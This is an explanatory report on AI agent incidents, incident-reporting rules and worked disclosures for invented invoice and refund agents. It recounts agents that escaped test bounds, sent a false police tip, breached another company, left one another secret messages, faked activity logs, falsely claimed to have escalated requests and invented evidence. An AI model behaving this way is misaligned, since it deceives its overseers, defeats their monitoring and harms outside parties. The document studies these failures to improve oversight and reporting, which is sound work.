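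The third clock is the hardest to interpret because "repair" can mean several things. Switching off internet access prevents the same failure in Anthropic's evaluations, but businesses that use Haiku 4.5 with web access still have the same model. Anthropic also built a tool to catch such actions, and it blocked every case in the company's October report. That is a good start, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, and it is keeping internet access off until it confirms that the tool works reliably.

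Understanding why a model misbehaved takes even longer. On 31 August, a month after Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said that the company was still analysing them. Anthropic's assessment of AISI's case came out on 23 October, 80 days after the institute published its report. A disclosure should specify which kind of repair a deadline covers, because an hour is reasonable for suspending an agent but not for explaining what it did.

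### Why case reports don't give failure rates

Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 test records found three incidents, or one per 47,000 records. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs (21%, 95% interval about 10% to 36%). The second rate is almost 10,000 times the first, although both concern Claude models in security exercises.

The two figures measure different things. Anthropic counted break-ins, one of which spanned four runs, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action that affected real people or organisations. Anthropic searched every test in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, whereas AISI deliberately gave its model internet access. Neither figure measures how often an invoice agent would pay the wrong supplier. AISI's result is still more informative than most case reports because it includes the number of runs in which nothing went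 wrong.

A count of failures also depends on how thorough the search was. Anthropic's first search used an AI agent to save time, and it missed a group of records from tests that had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found these records in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator. The records included a fourth break-in from January that had gone undetected for about seven months.

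Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four break-ins and no others as severe.

The statement "We found no other cases" sounded reassuring on 9 September, but the model had already sent the false tip and all 20 visa applications by then. Anthropic had been looking for failures as serious as the break-ins, and looked for milder ones later. Such a statement is informative only if the company also says what would have counted as a case.

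Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the October report that disclosed the tip, sorts the milder cases into four groups: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, bypassing a fee or an access token to reach data, and using the URL shorteners. The company judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact. It did not name most of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

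Those are good reasons to withhold names, but not numbers. As Rijo notes, the report omits the number of incidents, the number of records Anthropic reviewed, and the share of runs in which a model misbehaved. Nobody outside the company has verified the findings. Readers learn that a model may submit a form it shouldn't, but not whether this happens once in 100 tasks or once in a million.

Published cases also over-represent the companies that look for failures and report them. Anthropic appears in three of these five cases, largely because it searched hundreds of millions of records and published what it found. A developer that never searched its records would have nothing to report and would look safer. OpenAI has also disclosed more than the Hugging Face breach. Cross reports that in September OpenAI described agents that had interacted unexpectedly with the websites of several US government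 bodies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Companies that publish their agents' failures face consequences that silence would avoid, at least for a while. ABC News reports that the Hugging Face breach led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. Anthropic's October disclosure drew a public rebuke from the White House, which called reporting such incidents "not optional". Some of this criticism is fair, since the police did wait 81 days. But if people treat every published failure as proof that its publisher is the worst offender, other companies will look less hard for their own.

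Agent failures are probably even less visible at deployers than at developers. A developer keeps the records of its own tests and can search them together, while the records of deployed agents are spread across thousands of businesses. The Replit case became public because an angry customer with a large following wrote about it as it happened. A wholesaler whose agent loses $4,000 has little reason to tell anyone except its bank. The shortage of deployment cases therefore isn't evidence that deployed agents rarely fail.

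A company that wants to publish a failure rate can first test how well its search finds failures. Suppose it hides 50 records of known failures among its real records, and the search finds 40. The search then finds about 80% of failures of that kind, so if it also finds 12 real failures, the true number is probably nearer 15. If the agent completed 30,000 tasks in that period, the company could report about one failure per 2,000 tasks. The estimate is rough, but it would let a buyer compare two agents, which the case reports don't.

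## Incident-reporting rules and whether they catch failures

According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), no break-in by an AI agent had clearly met the definition of a reportable incident in American state law by the end of November 2026. These laws mostly require a report only after death, injury or enormous losses, and they apply only to developers of the most advanced models. Federal guidance from October 2026 defines incidents much more broadly and includes near-misses, but it is voluntary. A company that runs an ordinary agent therefore has to decide for itself what counts as an incident.

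### What companies must report, and when

| Rule | What counts | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | The developer, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |
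| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", of four kinds | The frontier developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Essentially the same as SB 53 | The frontier developer, to a new state office | 72 hours |
| US federal practices of October 2026 | A control incident or near-miss | The organisation running the agent, to those affected, the government and the public | Voluntary |

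If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both state laws require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, defines the four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
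- A catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to produce this behaviour don't count.

Large developers that fail to report can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no civil penalty for them.

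New York's deadline is shorter, and a developer can't delay its start as easily. According to the act's text on the New York State Senate website, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Suppose engineers see strong signs of an incident on 1 March and finish investigating on 21 March. The report would be due on 4 March in New York, but in California the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 21 March and has until 5 April.

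This difference matters because companies often want to finish investigating before they report. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal. It later apologised and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. But even New York's deadline doesn't help while a failure goes undetected, as Anthropic's false police tip did.

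Companies outside the frontier laws must still disclose some incidents. American public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). All 50 states also require companies to notify people when a security breach exposes certain personal data. One of these state laws might apply if the wholesaler's invoice agent leaked customers' bank details, but probably none would if the agent paid $4,000 into the wrong account.

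### The American practices of October 2026

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is joint guidance from the US government's standards institute (NIST), an intelligence agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). "Super intelligence" is the term the government now prefers for AI. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy them.

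It defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise limits that its operator set to define the task or ensure human oversight. The limits can be implicit, and the event counts even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. It defines a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

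The ten practices fall into five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build organisational and staff readiness |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes |
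| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Share information publicly |

A small deployer could copy several steps from the preparation stage. An organisation should decide in advance how to respond to particular scenarios, build a way to cut an agent off quickly, run drills, and open a channel for outsiders to report problems. It should also score incidents by severity, but the agencies list severity scores as future work, so for now each organisation has to devise its own scale.

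According to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), the guidance also calls for outside auditors and policies on when to take a model or test offline. Under the guidance, executives should be told the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

The definition of a control incident depends on instructions and limits rather than harm, which gives odd results for a deployer. Suppose the invoice agent sends $4,000 to the wrong account:

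- If it got round the approved supplier list, this is a control incident.
- If it confused two similar names on the list, it broke no limit, so this probably isn't one.
- If a fraudster hid an instruction in the invoice, the agencies treat the payment as instructed, so they wouldn't class it primarily as a control incident.

The agencies have a good reason for this distinction. Older cybersecurity rules already cover attacks, and the agencies wanted a category for agents that escape their controls without an attacker. But in all three cases, the wholesaler loses $4,000 and its supplier goes unpaid. The wholesaler's own definition of an incident should start with the wrong payment and leave the cause for the investigation.

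### Why California did not count the Hugging Face breach

Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Two of the four kinds of incident in SB 53 require death or bodily injury, and neither was reported. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, and the breach was also far from that.

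The fourth kind, deception, is a closer match. METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But the law also requires the deception to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and whether it does is a matter of judgement.

The statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself, which is a narrower exception than Mission Local suggests when it describes the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skill, which doesn't obviously qualify. The requirement of catastrophic risk is therefore a stronger reason for the state's conclusion than the fact that the agents were being tested.

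A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That is a reasonable explanation for excluding a stolen laptop or a phishing email, but it is less convincing for agents that escaped their developer's control and attacked another company, since the legislature listed both AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among its reasons for passing the law.

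The EU's position is less clear. OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta point out that OpenAI may not have had to report it, because the breach arguably caused none of the harms in the definition of a serious incident. The European Commission's guidance does include cybersecurity breaches in that definition, but the guidance isn't binding.

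### A stress test with ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether reporting criteria detect the incidents they are meant to catch. They drew up eight criteria from AI laws and from rules in fields such as public health and finance:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an existing exclusion apply, for example for military uses?
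3. Did it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, stolen model weights, or a developer's loss of control? If so, it needs a response even without confirmed harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
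7. Did it cause permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. If it was a near-miss, did it reveal a weakness that affects other systems or countries?

The researchers then applied the criteria to ten incidents, asking at which step each would trigger a response and on what evidence. They also varied the details to see when the result would change.

There were three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate a response, not that an agent hands a decision to a human. "Alert" means governments should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

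| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Users made sexualised deepfakes with Grok | Escalate | Severe when counted together |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed its database | Alert | Near-miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when counted together |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert | Warning sign without severe harm |
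| Alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Military targeting systems | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn authorities about a future school shooter | Discard | AI was not a cause |
| Russian influence campaigns used AI-written fake news | Escalate | Pattern, spread and lasting damage |
| Pro-Kremlin websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and lasting damage |

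Of the ten incidents, five were escalated, two led to an alert and three were discarded. A discarded incident may still need a national investigation or a lawsuit, so this doesn't mean that the criteria missed three incidents.

Two of the five escalations, the deepfakes and the psychological harm, did not reach "severe" in any single category on the researchers' own scale. The researchers rated them severe only after considering the combined harm, but the scale gives no method for combining harms, so other assessors could have decided differently. Ten incidents, assessed by the people who designed the criteria, are useful for finding weaknesses but can't show how often the criteria work.

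A company would also have to adapt the international steps. The wholesaler could replace them by asking whether the failure affected anyone outside the company and whether the company can undo the damage.

### Four reasons rules miss incidents

Many rules require a report only after harm is confirmed, even when the people who see the danger can't see the harm. A developer may know that someone has stolen its model's weights without learning what the thief did with them. Public health rules, by contrast, require countries to report any case of smallpox at once, without waiting for a death count. The third criterion likewise requires an immediate report when a developer loses control, so it would probably have caught the Hugging Face breach.

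Gomez and colleagues report that SB 53 covers stolen weights only if death, bodily injury or property damage follows, but they cite the definition used for whistleblower protections. The separate definition for incident reports leaves out property damage, so the reporting duty is even narrower than they suggest. A theft of weights that led to $10 million in losses but no deaths or injuries would not meet the incident-report test for stolen weights, or reach the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

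A second weakness of reporting rules is that assessors judge incidents one at a time. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, and an assessor who looked at each image separately could miss the scale of the harm. Ten false $490 invoices create the same problem for the wholesaler. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to combine incidents that have the same root cause.

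Some thresholds are also hard to apply. Before reporting a breach of fundamental rights under the EU AI Act, a developer has to work out which laws apply, what would breach each one, and what evidence of a breach would look like in its data. SB 53's figures of 50 people and $1 billion are easy to apply but very high. They define only catastrophic risk, contrary to the impression the paper gives. A single death caused by loss of control of a model would still be reportable.

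DORA's thresholds are more practical. They include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, and a financial impact above €100,000. A company could use the same measures with lower thresholds.

The fourth weakness is that most rules are written for events with a beginning and an end. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. That problem has no single start date. A rule that required a report whenever the problem existed would be triggered permanently, but without such a rule regulators may never hear about it.

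### Monitoring the rate of failure

For such continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues propose a method from finance. Financial firms expect some fraud, so they monitor their losses and respond when these exceed a set limit. AI companies would first have to agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously and decide how large a rise should trigger a report.

The same method would suit frequent small errors by an agent. Suppose the invoice agent makes an average of four wrong payments a month, and the errors are independent of one another. The number will vary by chance, so the wholesaler has to choose a count at which to investigate. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events, gives these results:

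| Investigate at | False alarms while the average is still 4 | Chance of detection each month if the average doubles to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 wrong payments | 11% of months | 69% |
| 10 wrong payments | 0.8% of months | 28% |

With the higher trigger, the wholesaler would have a false alarm about once every ten years, but would take three to four months on average to notice that the error rate had doubled. The lower trigger is probably better, since its false alarms would take up only an afternoon every nine months or so.

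A tolerance can make an unacceptable level of harm look normal. If the agent has always made four wrong payments a month, a rule triggered only by increases will never prompt an investigation into those errors. A tolerance also counts a $50 error the same as a $50,000 error unless the company weights errors by amount. It should therefore supplement a rule for serious single events.

There is also too little shared data to set industry-wide tolerances for agents. Mawson (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* that a public database has recorded 30 agent incidents since 2022. OpenAI alone has disclosed 53 cases of agents uploading users' images to outside platforms. The two counts clearly cover different things, so nobody can calculate a normal rate from them.

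### Proposals to widen the rules

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

1. Require developers to report near-misses.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to identify whose agent took an action.
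5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The third recommendation would address a clear weakness in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate, but the inquiry covered only 18 days, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. Their report was still valuable, but a company shouldn't choose which parts of its own failure outsiders may examine.

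Near-misses are harder to cover with reporting rules. They often give the earliest warning of failures, but Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires companies to report them. A developer whose agents carry out millions of tasks could have thousands of near-misses, far more than a regulator could review. A workable rule might require individual reports of the most serious near-misses and monthly totals for the rest.

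GovAI's brief concerns frontier developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), by Matias and Zhang of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, calls for broader coverage. Matias and Zhang argue that the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to an agent's risk, and that better criteria would be how autonomous the agent is, where it operates and which tools it can use. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

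Matias and Zhang also argue that reporting should extend across the supply chain. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where its developer can't see what it does. Even a frontier developer might never learn that a wholesaler's agent had paid the wrong account, so a duty that applies only to developers would miss this failure.

The main objection is again the cost of handling reports from so many deployers. Matias and Zhang recommend infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, which would help. Deployers could also send minor incidents to their supplier, which could report any pattern across its customers. But somebody would have to define each party's duties. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as an area for further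 work.

### How organisations respond to failures

Reporting is only one part of what happens after a failure. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues collected 9,705 entries from three AI incident databases for *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), with one news article representing each entry. They used language models to extract the reported responses and classified 6,893 of the entries.

The researchers began with the taxonomy of safeguards developed by Saeri and colleagues, but it did not cover many of the responses they found, so they added four categories: corrective and restrictive actions, legal and regulatory enforcement, financial and market measures, and avoidance or denial. These account for about 40% of all labels, and at least one appears in more than three-quarters of the classified entries.

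A company that bases its incident plan on a standard list of safeguards may therefore leave out some of the most common responses, such as restricting a product, paying compensation or dealing with a lawsuit. The invoice agent's sample disclosure has this gap, since it includes a promise to tell the supplier about a mistaken payment but no promise to pay the supplier promptly.

Popchanovska and colleagues argue that denial can prolong harm by delaying information that regulators, courts and the public need. They take this argument from theories of safety and crisis communication and did not measure the delays. Their data also can't show which responses worked or whether companies did what they announced. News articles probably over-represent lawsuits and denials too, because quiet repairs are rarely reported.

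### Public or confidential reports

California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, once a year from 2027. Officials can pass reports to the legislature and the governor, but CalMatters (2025) notes that those copies may have trade secrets removed. New York's law "expands access to critical safety incident reports" compared with California's, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

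There are two good arguments for keeping incident reports confidential. A detailed report may describe an unrepaired security flaw, and a company may be more candid if journalists and competitors won't read it. California's legislature gave the first reason when it exempted the reports from public disclosure, warning that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

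But outsiders learn very little from a confidential report. If an agent product starts deleting customers' files in March, an anonymised total published the following year won't help a business that uses the same product in April. Outsiders also can't tell whether the regulator did anything. At the August hearing, the chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

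NIST's workshop slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separate incident reporting from information sharing, two activities that this debate often combines. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority, while information sharing is a continuing exchange in which companies, researchers, governments and civil society learn from one another. A company could keep its formal report confidential and still share a technical warning within days.

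Safe harbours offer another compromise. A safe harbour protects a company from some penalties if it reports early and honestly. A simple calculation shows why it could help. Let R be the cost of reporting an incident, p the chance that someone discovers it anyway, L the loss if that happens, and F the fine for hiding it. A company that cares only about money will report when:

**R < p × (L + F)**

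Suppose an incident would cost a developer $2 million in lawsuits and lost sales if it became public, whether through the developer's own report or someone else's discovery, and the fine for hiding it is $1 million. Reporting makes financial sense only if the chance of discovery is above 67%. If a safe harbour cuts the cost of reporting to $500,000, that threshold falls to 17%. Better ways to identify agents would also help by raising the chance of discovery, so GovAI's fourth and sixth recommendations support each other.

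Confidentiality also lowers R, but it limits what outsiders can learn, whereas a safe harbour reduces punishment. A safe harbour is usually the better choice if its protection is limited. It should shield a company from fines for an incident it reports promptly, but not from claims by the people harmed, and a company that hid evidence should lose the protection. International aviation rules similarly require near-misses to be investigated without assigning blame.

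The best arrangement is probably a prompt confidential report to an authority, direct notice to those affected, and a public summary once the flaw is fixed. The summary needs a deadline, or a company could delay it indefinitely by saying repairs are continuing.

### What an incident-handling disclosure should state

A useful disclosure answers seven questions. For the invoice agent, the answers might be:

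| What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Definition | "An incident is a payment to the wrong account, for the wrong amount or without a required approval, whatever the cause. A near-miss is one that we stopped before the money left." |
| Severity scale | "Level 1 is a loss below $1,000, Level 2 is $1,000 to $10,000, and Level 3 is anything higher. We add together losses with the same cause." |
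| Owner | "The finance director." |
| Deadlines | "We check all payments weekly. After finding an incident, we suspend the agent within an hour, tell the supplier what we know within a day and finish our investigation within 30 days." |
| Evidence kept | "The invoice, the agent's instructions, permissions and model version, and a log of its actions, for two years." |
| Who is told | "The supplier and our bank, always. The software vendor, if its product may be at fault. Our insurer, at Level 3. Anyone can report a problem to the accounts office." |
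| Conditions for restart | "The finance director approves it after someone who did not build the agent has reproduced the failure and shown that the repair prevents it." |

The wholesaler should record the model version and permissions as soon as it finds an incident, because the vendor may replace the model before the investigation ends. It should also send suppliers a first notice before it knows the cause. A message such as "We may have paid your invoice into the wrong account and are checking" lets the supplier contact its own bank the same day.

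The restart condition will sometimes be impossible to meet, because an agent may behave differently when someone repeats the same task. If 20 attempts don't reproduce the failure, its true rate could still be as high as 14%. The wholesaler could then restart the agent with fewer permissions, for example by sending every payment to the clerk for a month. It would restore the $500 limit only if the clerk and the weekly checks find no similar error.

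## A completed disclosure for an invented refund agent

The retailer, its agent and all the figures in this example are fictional. The retailer sells kitchen equipment online to households and small restaurants in the UK. Its agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and delivery record, and can tell the payment system to return money to the card that paid for the order. It never sees the card number. In a typical month it pays 9,200 refunds itself, averaging £35 each, and sends the other 800 requests to a refund team.

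*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's consumer law enforcer, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), includes a refund agent among its examples. The CMA advises businesses to take account of customers' legal rights and their own returns terms, have someone with appropriate experience regularly review the agent's exchanges, and fix problems quickly. A business is as responsible for its agent as for an employee, even if another company built the agent, and breaking the law can lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. But the CMA doesn't ask businesses in this guidance to publish entries like the five below.

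The right-hand column of each table shows who receives each statement. "Public" means anyone. "Business" means the regulator and the restaurants, which have trading accounts and place larger orders. "Regulator" means that the retailer keeps the detail ready in case the CMA asks for it, since no rule requires filing it. Just as the wholesaler withholds its payment limit, the retailer withholds figures that mainly protect it from fraud, and tells the public that it does so.

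### Safety criteria

| Version 2, 1 December 2026 | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| "The agent returns money only to the card that paid for the order, and never more than the customer paid." | Public |
| "It declines to discuss or refund an order that doesn't belong to the signed-in customer." | Public |
| "It never refuses a refund. If it can't approve one, it sends the request to the refund team." | Public |
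| "It never tells a customer that the team has a request unless a ticket exists." | Public |
| "It keeps no memory of other customers' cases." | Business |
| "The payment software enforces the card rule and the refund limit, whatever the agent attempts." | Business |

The agent can decline to take an action, but only a person can refuse a customer a refund. A customer who is wrongly refused might not know their legal rights and might give up.

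The rule about tickets is needed because agents can claim to have escalated a request when they haven't. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a customer demands far more than a support agent may pay, and Finance hasn't approved the payment. One wrong response is to claim that Finance has the request. In another task, the company instructs the agent to give customers this false answer instead of telling them about a refusal. The retailer should therefore count its 800 escalations from ticket records, not from what the agent told customers.

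Memory is a risk because an agent can turn a few old cases into a rule. *MemEvoBench* (2026) gives the example of an agent that remembers full refunds for lost parcels and starts giving them for parcels that customers signed for. Another agent reads a forum post about dishonest customers and starts automatically declining certain requests from anyone who returns more than 15% of their orders.

### Escalation and halting

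| Version 2, 1 December 2026 | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| "A person decides every refund above a set amount. We withhold the amount from the public to prevent fraud." | Public |
| "The amount is £100." | Business |
| "A person also decides if one customer's refunds would pass £200 in 30 days." | Regulator |
| "The agent escalates if the records conflict, if it can't tell which returns period applies, or if the customer disputes the amount or asks for a person." | Public |
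| "If nobody is available, the request waits. The team replies within one working day." | Public |
| "The agent halts a case after two failed payments." | Business |
| "All refunds by the agent halt if they reach £2,000 in an hour." | Regulator |
| "Anyone on the refund team can halt the agent. Unfinished cases go to the team. In 20 tests, no refund left more than five seconds after the halt." | Business |

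Of the 800 escalations, 500 are for amounts above £100 and 300 are for other reasons. The entry defines doubt by facts an auditor can look up, such as a courier's signature for a parcel the customer reports missing.

The £100 limit is in the payment software because agents don't follow every instruction. In an example from *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a support agent correctly opened a ticket for an $899 refund because its limit was $500. But it treated another of its instructions, a script for talking customers out of refunds, as an attack and ignored it. That may have been good for customers, but a company can't rely on an agent to choose which rules to follow.

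### Human oversight

| Version 2, 1 December 2026 | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| "Four trained advisers decide the escalated requests. They can pay, reduce or refuse a refund, or halt the agent, without a manager's agreement." | Public |
| "An adviser who refuses a refund gives the customer a written reason." | Public |
| "Advisers see the order, the courier's record, all messages and the reason for escalation." | Business |
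| "They handle about 800 requests a month and spend six minutes on each." | Business |
| "From September to November, they refused 24 of 40 planted false claims." | Business |
| "In November, they refused or reduced 48 of 800 real requests." | Regulator |
| "A supervisor checks 50 randomly chosen refunds paid by the agent each week." | Public |

At six minutes each, 800 requests take 80 hours a month, or about half of one full-time job.

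Advisers need the courier's record itself because an agent's summary may contain invented evidence. In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on tasks that included simulated refund and fraud cases. GPT-5.1 made up facts in 32% of its attempts at those cases.

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and how quickly they decide, because few changes or very fast decisions may mean they are approving without checking. The advisers' 6% rejection rate, combined with their results on the planted claims, gives a rough estimate of how many bad requests they miss. If advisers catch 60% of bad requests and refused or reduced 48, there were probably about 80 bad requests, and 32 got through. This assumes the planted claims are as hard to detect as the real ones, and that the advisers didn't refuse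 any valid requests.

### Risk class

| Version 2, 1 December 2026 | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| "Class 2 of 3 on our own scale, which uses the factors in Singapore's framework. Our finance risk manager, who did not build the agent, assessed it on 16 November 2026." | Public |
| "The agent can pay money without review, but only small amounts to the original card. It reads names, addresses and orders, but no card or bank numbers. It also reads messages and photos from strangers." | Public |
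| "Tool ratings: looking up orders is low risk, messaging customers is medium and paying refunds is high." | Regulator |
| "We will reassess it before any change to its model, tools, data, memory, limit or sales countries, before our returns policy or the law changes, after any Level 2 or 3 incident, if advisers catch fewer than half of planted claims, and by 16 May 2027 at the latest." | Business |

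The tool ratings follow OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, which suggests rating each tool by whether it can change anything, how reversible its actions are, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. These ratings are more informative than the overall class because most of this agent's risk comes from one tool. Refunds to shoppers aren't among the EU's high-risk uses.

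The returns policy belongs on the list of triggers even though changing it doesn't alter the agent. If the retailer extended its returns period from 30 to 60 days for Christmas, an agent still using the old rule would start making mistakes on the first day. CMA guidance gives a similar problem, an agent that sometimes overlooks an extended returns policy, as an example of something to fix quickly.

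### Incident handling

| Version 2, 1 December 2026 | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| "An incident is a refund of the wrong amount, to the wrong person or without a required approval, or a false or unauthorised statement to a customer, whatever the cause. A near-miss is one that we stopped before the money or message left." | Public |
| "The head of customer service is responsible. Anyone can report an error to the refund team." | Public |
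| "We pay any shortfall within one working day of confirming it. We don't reclaim overpayments from customers who asked honestly." | Public |
| "We keep the messages, action log, permissions and model version for two years." | Business |
| "Refunds of the affected kind restart after someone who did not build the agent has tested the repair." | Business |

The severity levels and deadlines are also public. Deadlines start when anyone at the retailer first notices the problem.

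| Level | What counts | Suspend affected refunds | Tell affected customers | Report first findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under £500 and fewer than 10 customers | One working day | Five working days | 30 days |
| 2 | £500 to £5,000, or 10 to 99 customers | One hour | Two working days | 14 days |
| 3 | Over £5,000, 100 or more customers, or one customer's details revealed to another | 15 minutes | 24 hours | 7 days |

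The retailer adds together errors with the same cause. If the agent misread a policy and wrongly paid 46 refunds of £35, the total would be £1,610, and the retailer would record one Level 2 incident instead of 46 Level 1 incidents.

NIST, NSA and CISA list unauthorised financial transactions as an example of a control incident. The retailer, like the wholesaler, counts every wrong payment, whatever the cause.

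Detection is the plan's weak point. The supervisor's weekly sample covers only about 2% of the refunds the agent pays. Customers who receive too little will probably complain, but few will report receiving too much.

### Vague versions of the same entries

| Entry | Vague version | What an outsider couldn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety criteria | "Our agent follows our refund policy and the law." | Whether the agent can refuse a refund or pay a different card |
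| Escalation and halting | "Complex cases go to our team." | Which cases are complex, and how soon anyone replies |
| Human oversight | "Experienced staff supervise the agent." | How much they review, whether they can overrule the agent and how many errors they catch |
| Risk class | "We have assessed the agent as medium risk." | Who assessed it, when, on what scale and what would change the result |
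| Incident handling | "We resolve errors promptly and notify customers where appropriate." | What counts as an error, when the deadline starts and who decides what is appropriate |

Suppose the retailer raised the agent's limit to £1,000, let it refuse claims and told the advisers to spend 20 seconds on each request. The retailer could keep publishing all five vague versions, but several of the full statements would become false. Outsiders could find this out, because a shopper could show a refusal from the agent, and a restaurant could notice that the agent had paid its £400 refund without a person's approval.

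### What 600 tests without an error show

Before the retailer published the disclosure, its supervisor rechecked a random sample of 600 refunds the agent had paid without review, deciding each one without seeing the agent's reasoning. This took 60 hours, and she found no errors. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 3 ÷ 600 = 0.5%, or 46 of the 9,200 refunds paid without review each month.

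That limit assumes the supervisor notices every error. If she noticed only 60% of them, as the advisers did, her 600 checks would be equivalent to about 360 perfect ones, and the upper limit would rise to 0.83%, or 77 wrong refunds a month.

A random sample also contains few of the hardest cases. Sakib and colleagues designed many of their refund and fraud cases so that the first information an agent sees points to the wrong decision, while the decisive evidence is in the order history or internal notes. The eight models they tested scored 32% to 55% on the decisions, even though some cautious alternatives earned most of the credit. Newer models may do better.

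If 1% of the retailer's unreviewed refunds were this misleading, the sample of 600 would contain about six. The agent could get 39% of such cases wrong and still have a 5% chance of getting all six right. The retailer should test misleading cases separately and publish the result next to the 0.5%. If the agent handled 100 of them without an error, the upper limit on its error rate for such cases would fall from 39% to 3%.

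The reviewed refunds probably lose more money than the unreviewed ones. If the 32 bad requests that advisers miss average £150, they cost £4,800 a month. At the average of £35, the 46 possible errors among the unreviewed refunds would cost at most about £1,600. Helping advisers catch more false claims therefore looks more useful than sending them more requests.

### If the retailer lowers the limit to £60

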